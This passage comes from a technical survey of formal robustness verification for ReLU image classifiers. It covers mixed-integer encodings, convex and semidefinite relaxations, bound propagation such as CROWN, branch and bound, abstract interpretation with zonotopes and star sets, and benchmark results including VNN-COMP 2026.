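The same encoding covers the other layers of an ordinary image classifier. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear. Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, needs one 0-or-1 variable for each value, with exactly one set to 1. The verifier can drop any value whose upper bound is below another's lower bound.

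Tjeng and colleagues ran the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images through several networks, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. Some networks had adversarial training, meaning that the training data included images altered by an attack. Others had certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst-case error. These are the results for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs (mean) | Rival digits ruled out by bounds (of 9) | Mean time | Images settled |
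|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s | 99.99% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s | 100% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s | 97.00% |
| Two layers of 200, adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s | 100% |
| One layer of 500, certified (semidefinite) | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s | 83.55% |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, yet one took almost 40 times as long as the other. The main difference is the number of unstable ReLUs, which is a much better guide to difficulty than the total number of ReLUs. Even so, the 500-ReLU network took nearly seven times as long as the largest one despite having slightly fewer unstable ReLUs, perhaps because its bounds never ruled out a single rival digit. An earlier semidefinite method had already proved robustness for 372 of the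 images on which the MILP solver ran out of time. The network's training had been designed around that method.

The small certified network was the first MNIST classifier whose vulnerability was computed exactly. On 4.38% of test images, some allowed change makes the network give the wrong answer, and for each of the others there is a proof that no such change exists. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that most increases the network's error, had found failures on 4.11%. The gap grows with the size of the perturbation. On a network trained for changes of up to 0.4, the attack broke 39.22% of images and the exact figure was 48.98%, so relying on the attack would have overestimated the network's robustness by almost ten percentage points.

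Tjeng and colleagues also report that their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change to an image that makes an MNIST network misclassify it. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the ratio is approximate, but different hardware is unlikely to explain most of it. Their largest network, a residual classifier for the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset, had 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images. That rate overstates how well the method works, because the network misclassified 73% of the images before any perturbation, and those images need no proof.

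The approach is still in use. Ladner and colleagues list it among the techniques in α,β-CROWN, which applies it to smaller networks with tighter bounds from another method.

### Training a network to have fewer unstable ReLUs

If unstable ReLUs make verification slow, the network's developers can try to avoid them during training. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for each ReLU to the quantity that training minimises:

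    −tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. If l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to −1. If the signs differ, the penalty rises towards 1. In the small network, the penalty for each ReLU is about 0.995 on the full input square and about −0.865 on the smaller region where both sums lie in [0.25, 1.25]. Counting the unstable ReLUs wouldn't work as a penalty, because a tiny change to the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The bounds come from interval arithmetic, which is fast enough to repeat throughout training. Interval arithmetic may count some stable ReLUs as unstable, but it never misses an unstable one.

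Much of the improvement came before this penalty was added. For an adversarially trained MNIST network, the verifier proved robustness for only 19% of the images tried, even with an hour per image. Xiao and colleagues then retrained the network to keep its weights small and set the smallest ones to zero, which leaves fewer variables in each linear constraint. With two minutes per image, the verifier then proved robustness for 89%. Removing ReLUs that were almost always on or almost always off raised this to 91.58%, and the stability penalty raised it to 94.33%. Accuracy on unperturbed images fell only from 99.17% to 98.68% across these steps.

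A stronger penalty makes verification faster but lowers accuracy. A strong penalty left 16% as many unstable ReLUs as no penalty and made verification 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by 1.00%. Weaker penalties made verification 4 to 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-10. For changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, the penalty raised the share of images with a proof from 7.09% to 20.27%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under the PGD attack fell from 31.28% to 26.78%. The retrained network is easier to verify but may well be less robust than the original. A user who needs proofs might still prefer it, since a guarantee for 20% of images is more useful to them than unproved robustness on 31%.

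### Using fewer 0-or-1 variables

Training changes the network, which isn't an option if it is already in use. Xu, Zhang and Du (2026), in *SART*, keep the network as it is and try to encode it with fewer 0-or-1 variables. They start from the identity

    ReLU(z) = (z + |z|) / 2

and ask when a linear program can handle |z| by itself. The usual trick is to write z as v − w, with v and w both at least 0, and to replace |z| with v + w. This is correct only if v or w is 0. For z = 1, the choice v = 1, w = 0 gives the right answer, 1, but v = 101, w = 100 gives 201. If the program is minimising v + w, it will pick the right pair without any help. If it is maximising v + w, it will make both as large as it can, and only a 0-or-1 variable can stop it. An absolute value inside an equality constraint, where nothing pushes v + w down, also needs one.

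SART saves variables only in the last layer of ReLUs, because only that layer feeds directly into the quantity being minimised or maximised. There, a lower bound on the output requires variables only for ReLUs with negative output weights, and an upper bound only for those with positive weights. The standard encoding uses a variable for every unstable ReLU for both bounds, so SART needs exactly half as many for that layer over the two calculations together.

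Because both output weights in the small network are positive, SART needs no variables to find the minimum of y and two to find the maximum, while the standard encoding needs two for each. But the property "y is at most 2.5" depends only on the maximum, so SART saves no variables for this query. The big-M encoding shows more directly why the minimum needs none. Its upper limits on h stop h from being too large, and they are unnecessary when minimising y because that already pushes h down.

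Xu and colleagues state a theorem that the number of variables can't be reduced further if the encoding is to stay sound and complete, assuming P ≠ NP (NP-complete problems such as this one have no fast general algorithm). This can't be true of every network. If one hidden neuron's weighted sum is always twice another's, the two ReLUs switch on and off together, and one variable is enough for both. P ≠ NP alone also can't establish such an exact count, because halving the variables again would still leave an exponential number of cases. The claim makes more sense for encodings that treat each ReLU separately.

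Xu and colleagues tested SART on ten networks with at most 1,800 ReLUs, using 100 queries for each and a limit of 2,000 seconds. SART cut the average time by 10.0% to 34.4% when timeouts were left out, and by 1.8% to 23.5% when they were counted as 2,000 seconds. On the largest network, 78 of the 100 queries timed out with SART, compared with 79 with the standard encoding. The standard encoding, as printed in the paper, uses one constant M on both sides, which Tjeng and colleagues found very slow. SART's saving over an encoding with separate bounds could be different.

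Their full verifier, LayerABS, benefits more from the idea because it works through the network one layer at a time, treating each layer as if it were the last. It needs both a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, so the halving applies in full. On six MNIST networks, LayerABS timed out on 10 to 25 queries out of 100, while Tjeng's verifier timed out on 20 to 47. However, LayerABS with the standard encoding did almost as well, timing out on 12 to 26, so most of the improvement over Tjeng's verifier must come from how LayerABS computes its bounds, not from having fewer variables.

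### Size and difficulty

ReluSplitter makes a query harder by adding unstable ReLUs without changing the network's outputs. The idea can be illustrated with the identity

    z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

which holds for any constant c. Take the region of the small network where z1 and z2 both lie in [0.25, 1.25], so that both ReLUs are stable and a linear program finds the exact maximum, 2. Now use the identity with c = 0.75 to compute z1 before passing it to its ReLU. The outputs are the same for every input, but the two new ReLUs are both unstable. The linear program now gives 2.25, so a property such as "y is at most 2.1", which needed no branching before, now needs some. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition allows three times the original time limit for the altered versions.

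Recent image classifiers give less artificial evidence. For a 2026 benchmark called Challenging Certified Training, Konstantin Kaulen used certified training to produce six networks and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. (TinyImageNet, in the last two rows, is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.)

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts |
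|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

At a radius of 2/255, the solver timed out more than twice as often on the wider CIFAR-10 network as on the standard one. At 8/255, width made no difference. There were also fewer timeouts at 8/255, whereas for a fixed network timeouts increase with the radius. Different networks were trained for each radius, and training for the larger one sacrificed a lot of accuracy to make robustness easier to prove.

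So many queries time out that it is unclear which network is more robust. At 2/255, the standard network is robust on between 66.04% and 72.62% of images, depending on how the unfinished queries would turn out. For the wide network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The competition used 60 of these queries, chosen to include many slow ones, and the best tool solved 38.

VGGNet-16, a classifier for full-sized photographs, has 138 million parameters, far more than any of these networks. Its benchmark includes changes to a single pixel and changes to all 150,528 input values at once. The first layer applies 64 filters, each to patches of 3 by 3 pixels, and has about 3.2 million ReLUs. Changing one pixel in the middle of the image affects at most 9 × 64 = 576 of them, and the rest of the layer keeps fixed values that the verifier can calculate. If every pixel can change, any of the 3.2 million may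 vary, and the verifier needs bounds for all of them to determine how many are unstable.

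## Image classifiers relaxed to convex programs

A mixed-integer solver gives exact answers, but its work can double with every unstable ReLU. A convex relaxation avoids splitting these ReLUs into cases, so a single linear program can bound the output. The bound may be too loose to prove the property, and tightening it takes more computation.

### The triangle relaxation

Take a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Its graph consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing both is the triangle with these three points as its corners, and each side of the triangle gives one inequality:

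    h ≥ 0
    h ≥ z
    h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

The first two inequalities hold because h is the larger of 0 and z. The third bounds h above by the line through (l, 0) and (u, u). Letting the 0-or-1 variable of the big-M encoding take any value from 0 to 1 gives the same triangle. Its area is −l·u/2, so halving both l and u quarters it.

In the small network the third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1, so the linear program's maximum is 3, the same value the mixed-integer solver started from. At the input (1, 0), z1 and z2 are both 1, but the triangles allow h1 = h2 = 1.5, a spurious counterexample to "y is at most 2.5".

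### Two neurons at once

The point z1 = 1, h1 = 1.5 lies in the triangle because it is a weighted average of two points the network can produce, with weight 3/4 on (2, 2) and 1/4 on (−2, 0). But z1 is −2 only at the input (−1, −1), where x1 is −1, so an average that includes this input can't have x1 = 1. The triangle depends only on the range of z1, so it doesn't account for this restriction on x1.

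A constraint on both neurons together can make use of it. The output y = h1 + h2 is a convex function of the inputs, so it lies on or below any plane that matches it at the four corners of the input square. At (1, 1) and (1, −1) the output is 2, and at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) it is 0. The plane through these four values gives

    h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1

Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2. The linear program now proves the property without splitting into cases.

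The previous section reached the same bound with h1 ≤ 1 + x2 and h2 ≤ 1 − x2, which each involve one neuron and its separate inputs. The joint constraint is stronger. For example, it proves that y exceeds x1 by at most 1.5, because it limits the difference to 1. Constraints on one neuron at a time can't prove this, because they can't rule out h1 = h2 = 1 at the input (0, 0), where the difference would be 2.

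Joint constraints are hard to find in larger networks because a verifier must choose which neurons to combine and with what coefficients, then prove a limit for the combination. With 300 unstable ReLUs, there are 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, allow only the coefficients −1, 0 and 1, which still leaves 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations for d neurons: 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. Finding the best limit for one combination may require checking all 2ᵈ activation patterns of its neurons. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that producing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is at least as hard as answering the original query.

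### The convex barrier

A verifier that relaxes each ReLU to a triangle can lose precision through the relaxation itself or through shortcuts in solving the resulting linear program. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much the bounds tighten without the shortcuts.

Salman and colleagues' framework covers methods that relax each activation function separately, including sigmoids and most max pooling. For a ReLU, the triangle is the tightest relaxation of this kind. Some verifiers solve the dual program instead, in which every candidate solution already gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop at any time. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the best bound from the original linear program, and that the same holds for a dual derived directly from the unrelaxed problem,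 which had seemed like it might do better. They call the resulting limit, which all these methods share, the convex relaxation barrier.

To see where the limit lies in practice, they solved the linear programs exactly. Each image needs two programs per hidden neuron to find the tightest l and u, plus one for each rival class. A network with 200 hidden ReLUs and ten classes therefore needs 409 linear programs per image. The experiments took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

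The table gives some of the results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs. Robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change. The mixed-integer solver ran for up to an hour per image, and where it timed out, the true error is known only as a range. The fast method, an algorithm by Wong and Kolter, solves the same linear programs approximately.

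| Training | Radius | True robust error | Upper bound, exact linear programs | Upper bound, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, exact solving lowered the bound by less than 10 percentage points and left at least 27 points of the gap, so the triangles caused most of it. In the last row, by contrast, exact solving removed 6.7 of the 7 points. That network had been trained to do well under Wong and Kolter's method, but it misclassified 39.22% of the unaltered images, so the tight bound is of little practical use.

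Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius at which they could prove robustness, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest successful changes found by the PGD attack were 1.5 to 5 times larger than the radius they could prove. Some of this gap may be due to the attack, which can miss smaller changes that would also cause misclassification.

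### What the barrier leaves out

According to Salman and colleagues, the triangle relaxation loses precision for three reasons. First, each neuron's triangle uses a separate range for z and ignores how different neurons' inputs are related. Second, loose ranges in earlier layers make the ranges in later layers looser. Third, every unstable ReLU adds another triangle. A method that improves on any of these points may get past the barrier.

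One such method relaxes a neuron's weighted sum and its ReLU together, as the constraint h1 ≤ 1 + x2 does. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* uses a tighter single-neuron relaxation in a fast propagation algorithm, and reports that it outperforms the strongest possible algorithm limited by the barrier. The name "single-neuron barrier", common in later papers, is slightly misleading because the limit applies to relaxations that describe a neuron only by z and h.

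The barrier is also a poor guide to what training can achieve, because a network can be trained to suit a loose method. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) note that the best certified training methods of the time all relied on interval arithmetic, the loosest method. Tighter relaxations had given worse results, apparently because they make the optimisation harder. But training with interval arithmetic constrains the network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy suffers.

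### Functions that a relaxation can bound exactly

Since training can adapt a network to its verifier, every function might have some network that computes it and that the verifier can bound exactly. Baader and colleagues ask when this is possible for continuous piecewise-linear functions, the kind that ReLU networks compute. They require the bounds to be exact on every input box.

Interval arithmetic cannot give exact bounds for |x|, whatever network is used. For example, if we write |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2. The triangles give (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1, which is exact. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex function of one variable has a network for which triangles give exact bounds. Interval arithmetic is enough for functions that only rise or only fall.

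With two variables, no finite ReLU network that computes even the maximum of x1 and x2 has exact triangle bounds on every box. This is surprising because the function is easy to bound by hand. Its largest value on a box is at the corner where both inputs are largest. But the theorem rules out only exact bounds. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier result that every continuous function has an approximating network for which even interval arithmetic gives bounds accurate to within any chosen error. That result doesn't show whether training would find such a network.

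Joint constraints solve the problem for the maximum function. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, write it as x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), with both inputs in [0, 1]. The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x1 − x2)/2 + 1/2, which gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the output. Adding a constraint that also involves x2, ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2, lowers the bound to 1, which is exact. The network passes x2 through a stable neuron, so a method that combines only unstable neurons would miss this constraint and still return 1.5.

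Joint constraints have a limit of their own, though. Mao and colleagues consider the best possible layer-by-layer relaxation, which treats all the neurons of a layer together, and give this network as a counterexample, with both inputs in [−1, 1]:

    u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
    u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5)
    output = |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|

The input (−1, −1) gives u1 = 2 and u2 = 0, and the input (−1, 1) gives u1 = 0 and u2 = 2. Any convex relaxation of the first layer must contain the midpoint, u1 = u2 = 1, although no input produces it. At that point the output would be 0, while its true minimum is 1. Constraints on the later layers can't exclude the point, because those layers would output 0 if they received it. Multiplying the output by 1,000 makes the error at least 1,000, so the error has no upper limit.

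Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem. A relaxation that covers all the layers is exact by definition, but Mao and colleagues prove that one covering any fixed fraction of them, even 99%, can have an arbitrarily large error on some network. They insert layers that pass their input on unchanged, until no block of layers relaxed together spans the critical part of the network.

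They also show that every piecewise-linear function can be computed by some network whose output the best layer-by-layer relaxation bounds exactly. Their construction adds a few final layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum. Building these layers requires knowing those values, which already answer the query, so the theorem offers no practical method. It does show that joint constraints, unlike triangle relaxations, don't restrict which functions a provable network can compute.

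### Joint constraints for a few chosen neurons

If joint constraints would take too much computation for every neuron, a verifier can use them for only a few. Shmuel and Katz do this in Marabou, the successor of Reluplex. Their method first computes ordinary bounds, then scores each unstable neuron by the average width of the output's estimated range across that neuron's separate cases. It picks the two or three highest-scoring neurons from one layer and computes a limit for each combination of coefficients. It can tighten a limit by recomputing it for every on-off pattern of the chosen neurons and keeping the loosest result, which is valid for all the patterns. It then solves linear programs with the new constraints to narrow the ranges of single neurons. The method does all this only before the search begins, because repeating it in every branch would take too long.

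They compared this with Marabou's usual bounds and with a version of their method that applies joint constraints to nearly all the neurons. They tested whether small MNIST networks are locally robust, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Most of the networks use leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small factor where an ordinary ReLU returns 0.

| Network | Queries | Solved, no joint constraints | Solved, a few neurons | Solved, nearly all neurons |
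|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and maximum | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

The partial method solved 99 more queries than Marabou's usual bounds, but 65 of these came from a single network. On the network with products and softmax, the version with constraints on nearly all neurons solved every query, so the extra constraints can be worth computing when time allows. Easier queries were generally faster without joint constraints. No network had more than 800 hidden neurons. Shmuel and Katz leave comparisons with established multi-neuron methods such as PRIMA and k-ReLU to future work.

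### Semidefinite programs

A semidefinite program can relate neurons to one another without anyone choosing which ones to combine. It begins with an exact description of the ReLU that replaces the "or" with a product:

    h ≥ 0,   h ≥ z,   h·(h − z) = 0

The equation requires h to be either 0 or z. Salman and colleagues credit this approach to a 2018 paper by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, who turned the ReLU into a quadratic constraint and then relaxed the resulting problem. The relaxation gives each product a variable of its own and puts them all in a "lifted" matrix. For one ReLU, the matrix is

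    1   z   h
    z   Z   P
    h   P   H

where Z, P and H stand for z², z·h and h². The ReLU equation becomes H = P, which is linear. Since z lies between l and u, (z − l)·(z − u) can't be positive, and this gives Z ≤ (l + u)·z − l·u.

Requiring Z, P and H to equal the products would make the problem non-convex again. The program instead requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, which means that for any numbers a, b and c, the value the matrix implies for (a + b·z + c·h)² must be at least 0. The square of a real number is never negative, so the relaxation keeps every point where Z, P and H equal the products, but it also admits some points where they don't.

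For the whole small network, the matrix has five rows, for 1, x1, x2, h1 and h2. The ReLU equations are h1² = h1·(x1 + x2) and h2² = h2·(x1 − x2). Adding them and rearranging gives

    (y − x1)² + (h1 − h2 − x2)² = x1² + x2²

The right-hand side is at most 2, so y − x1 is at most √2, and y is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. These steps also hold for the entries of the lifted matrix, and the maximum of the semidefinite program is exactly 1 + √2. The program therefore proves that y is at most 2.5, which the triangles could not do. The joint constraint is tighter and gives the true maximum of 2.

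For a single ReLU, the triangle can be the tighter relaxation. With l = −1 and u = 9, the triangle limits h to at most 0.9 at z = 0. The lifted matrix allows Z = 9 there, so h can be as large as 1.5. Salman and colleagues likewise say that triangles can be tighter when a layer has only one neuron. A verifier can add the triangle inequalities to the semidefinite program to get the advantages of both.

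The disadvantage is the size of the matrix, which has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 distinct entries for n variables because it needs one for every pair. The small network needs 15 entries. An MNIST classifier with 784 pixels and 1,000 ReLUs needs about 1.6 million, and the largest MNIST network in the previous section, with 48,064 ReLUs, would need about 1.2 billion if the program included them all. Baader and colleagues describe semidefinite methods, including one from 2020, as tighter but less efficient. Salman and colleagues didn't see how to extend the 2018 method to other functions, such as max pooling.

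### Linear bound propagation

Solving two linear programs for every neuron is too slow for a verifier to do on a large network. Linear bound propagation avoids the solver. Its best-known versions are CROWN and DeepPoly, which Baader and colleagues describe as mathematically identical. Salman and colleagues show that such methods solve the same linear program greedily and approximately.

The method uses one line below each unstable ReLU and one above it:

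    α·z ≤ h ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l),   with α between 0 and 1

The method works backwards from the output to the inputs, replacing every h with one of its two lines. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if h has a positive coefficient and the lower line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and the signs of its coefficients determine which corner of the input box maximises it. In the small network this gives y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2, which is at most 3, the same bound as the linear program gives.

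The two methods can disagree because the linear program keeps both lower sides of the triangle, while bound propagation has to settle on one lower line. Suppose we want a lower bound on y − x1, whose true minimum is 0. The lower lines give

    y − x1 ≥ α1·(x1 + x2) + α2·(x1 − x2) − x1

If α1 and α2 are each 0 or 1, the bound is −1 for all four choices. If both are 1/2, the right-hand side is 0 at every input and the bound is exact. The linear program also gives 0. CROWN chooses each α by a simple rule based on l and u. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to improve the final bound. Ladner and colleagues report that it tunes the bounds of the intermediate layers at the same time.

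The method must compute bounds for each neuron before it can draw that neuron's two lines, and this work grows with the number of preceding layers. According to Salman and colleagues, the total time therefore grows with the square of the network's depth. But most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Some earlier methods always made the lower line parallel to the upper one, which produces shapes called zonotopes.

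### Branch and bound

Relaxations alone can't settle every query, so complete verifiers use them inside branch and bound, as the mixed-integer solver did in the previous section. Each time the search fixes a ReLU as on or off, an exact line replaces that ReLU's triangle. This may also narrow the ranges of later neurons, which can make other ReLUs stable without further splits.

Bound propagation is faster than solving a linear program for every branch, but in its basic form it bounds each branch over the whole input box and ignores the condition that defines the branch. Take the branch where the first ReLU is off, so that x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and y = h2, and suppose we want an upper bound on y + x2. The upper line for h2 gives

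    y + x2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 + x2 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1

Over the whole square, the right-hand side can be as large as 2, but in this branch it is at most 1. The β-CROWN method accounts for the branch condition by adding −β·(x1 + x2) to the right-hand side, with β at least 0. This term can't be negative in the branch, so the bound remains valid. With β = 1/2, the bound becomes 1, the true maximum in this branch. As with α, the verifier searches for values of β that give the best bound.

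The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two methods and also uses cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that remove false points and keep all the real ones. The joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 is one example. Shmuel and Katz describe two ways to obtain such constraints. One is to take them from a mixed-integer solver, which may be too slow for large networks. The other is to derive them from branches that the search has already ruled out. For example, if no solution has ReLUs 1, 2 and 3 all off, their 0-or-1 variables must add up to at least 1 in the rest of the search. The second method takes little computation, but it can't help until branching has begun.

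Mao and colleagues argue for tighter joint relaxations in every branch. They prove that the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more branches in the worst case than a single-neuron one, and that it sometimes needs exponentially fewer. But in their comparison, the single-neuron search closes a branch only when no unstable ReLUs remain in it. A practical verifier stops as soon as the bound proves the property, which may be much earlier. The theorem also doesn't count the time each branch takes, which is longer with a joint relaxation. They write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, overlooking the cutting planes in α,β-CROWN.

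### The ranking in 2026

VNN-COMP 2026 ranked thirteen tools. α,β-CROWN came first, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV and CORA. SuperSimple, which never splits into cases, came ninth. The top eight tools all ran on machines with a GPU, but so did the tool in tenth place and the one in last place.

A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" scored zero. Tools got no bonus for speed within the time limit. The organisers then scaled the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100, which gave every benchmark the same weight. Without scaling, a benchmark of small text classifiers with 1,080 queries would have counted for far more than Challenging Certified Training, which has 60.

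The share of queries that a tool solves depends heavily on who chose them. Ladner and colleagues explain that a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the others go into an extended track. The teams also proposed several of the benchmarks. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets the time limit for each query, and the limits can total at most six hours. A tool's score therefore doesn't indicate how likely it is to settle a query about some other network. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed the ReluSplitter benchmark partly because they found many existing queries too easy or too hard to reveal differences between modern verifiers.

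## Networks replaced by simpler sets or smaller networks before solving

A convex relaxation keeps every neuron in the network but describes each ReLU more loosely. A verifier can also simplify something larger, such as the set of values a whole layer can take, or the network itself. The replacement, called an abstraction, must cover everything the network can do, so that any property proved for the abstraction also holds for the network.

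### Rectangles around a sigmoid

Pulina and Tacchella (2010), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, had to abstract their network because its neurons used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). They replaced the network with linear constraints joined by "and", "or" and "not". According to Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, these constraints enclose the sigmoid's curve in a series of rectangles.

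For example, as z goes from 0 to 1, the sigmoid rises from 0.5 to about 0.73. A rectangle over this range allows any output h between these values. Suppose z is between 0 and 0.4, and the property is that h is at most 0.65. The solver may return z = 0.3 and h = 0.7. This counterexample is spurious, because the real sigmoid gives 0.57 at z = 0.3. If we split the rectangle at z = 0.5, the left half allows h to reach only 0.62, and the solver can prove the property.

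Abstraction and refinement works in a loop. The solver checks the abstraction, and if it finds no counterexample, the property holds. If it finds one, the verifier runs the real network on that input. If the network also breaks the property, the query is settled. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier makes the abstraction more precise and tries again. Later methods use the spurious counterexample to decide what to refine, which is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). Elboher and colleagues describe Pulina and Tacchella's refinement step as arbitrary. Pulina and Tacchella, who used the HySAT solver, also used spurious counterexamples to correct the network's misbehaviour automatically.

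The method handled only tiny networks. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) puts the size at six neurons, which would match Urban and Miné's count of three hidden neurons if the others are inputs and outputs. Elboher and colleagues mention a few dozen. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018) calls the paper seminal, but it wasn't the first attempt at verifying a network. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) credits Zakrzewski with the first method for simple networks with one hidden layer.

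### Carrying sets through the layers

Interval arithmetic carries a set through the network as a box for each layer. It is a case of abstract interpretation, a general theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed for ordinary programs in 1977. The theory allows other shapes, provided that each shape contains every value the layer can produce. The verifier then checks whether the last shape contains an output that breaks the property.

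A zonotope is a shape whose coordinates are linear functions of shared error terms, each with its own range, such as [−1, 1]. Because one error term can appear in several coordinates, a zonotope can record how those coordinates are related. Albarghouthi gives the example x + (−x), with x in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for this sum. If we instead write x as 0.5 + 0.5·e, then −x is −0.5 − 0.5·e and the sum is exactly 0.

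For the small network, the input square and the weighted sums are

    x1 = e1,        x2 = e2
    z1 = e1 + e2,   z2 = e1 − e2

Weighted sums turn a zonotope into another zonotope without any loss. An unstable ReLU doesn't, so the verifier has to enclose its graph. For z between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. A new error term gives the position between the lines:

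    h1 = z1/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
    h2 = z2/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
    y  = h1 + h2 = 1 + e1 + e3/2 + e4/2

So y lies between −1 and 3, while interval arithmetic gave 0 to 4. The upper bound is tighter because e2 cancels in the final sum, but the lower bound is looser because the line z/2 goes below zero, which a ReLU never does. A verifier can compute both ranges and keep their overlap, 0 to 3, but this still doesn't prove that y is at most 2.5.

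A star set is like a zonotope with linear constraints added on the error terms. These constraints let a verifier treat an unstable ReLU exactly, by cutting the star into an "on" part and an "off" part. Both parts are still star sets, whereas cutting a zonotope this way usually doesn't produce zonotopes. In the small network, the cuts produce four stars, one for each activation pattern, which together give the exact range of y, 0 to 2.

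Star sets therefore stay exact through weighted sums and stable ReLUs, but at an unstable ReLU they stay exact only if the verifier splits them. Each split can double the number of stars, although the verifier can drop empty ones. To avoid this growth, the verifier can keep a single star and describe h by the three inequalities of the triangle relaxation, which gives y between 0 and 3 for the small network. The tool NNV uses star sets.

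### AI2

Gehr and colleagues turned to abstract interpretation because encoding a network as a formula for a constraint solver didn't scale to larger networks, especially convolutional ones. Their verifier, AI2, represents the possible values at each layer with a shape, which can be a box, a zonotope or a general polyhedron. At each ReLU it splits the shape into an "on" part and an "off" part, processes each, and encloses the two results in a single shape. It can also keep up to N zonotopes separate, joining two only when there are more than N.

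The tests of AI2 allowed each pixel with a brightness of at least 1 − δ to take any value from its original brightness up to 1, independently of the others. Ten images and six values of δ, from 0.001 to 0.085, gave 60 properties for each of two datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. AI2 handled convolutional networks of up to 53,000 neurons, and took at most a minute and a half per property on MNIST and an hour on CIFAR-10.

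The number of properties proved depended heavily on the choice of shape. On an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, the analysis proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes and 43 with zonotopes. On the CIFAR-10 network of the same size, it proved 25 with boxes and 35 with zonotopes. Polyhedra are tighter still, but the analysis took several days with them even on the smallest networks.

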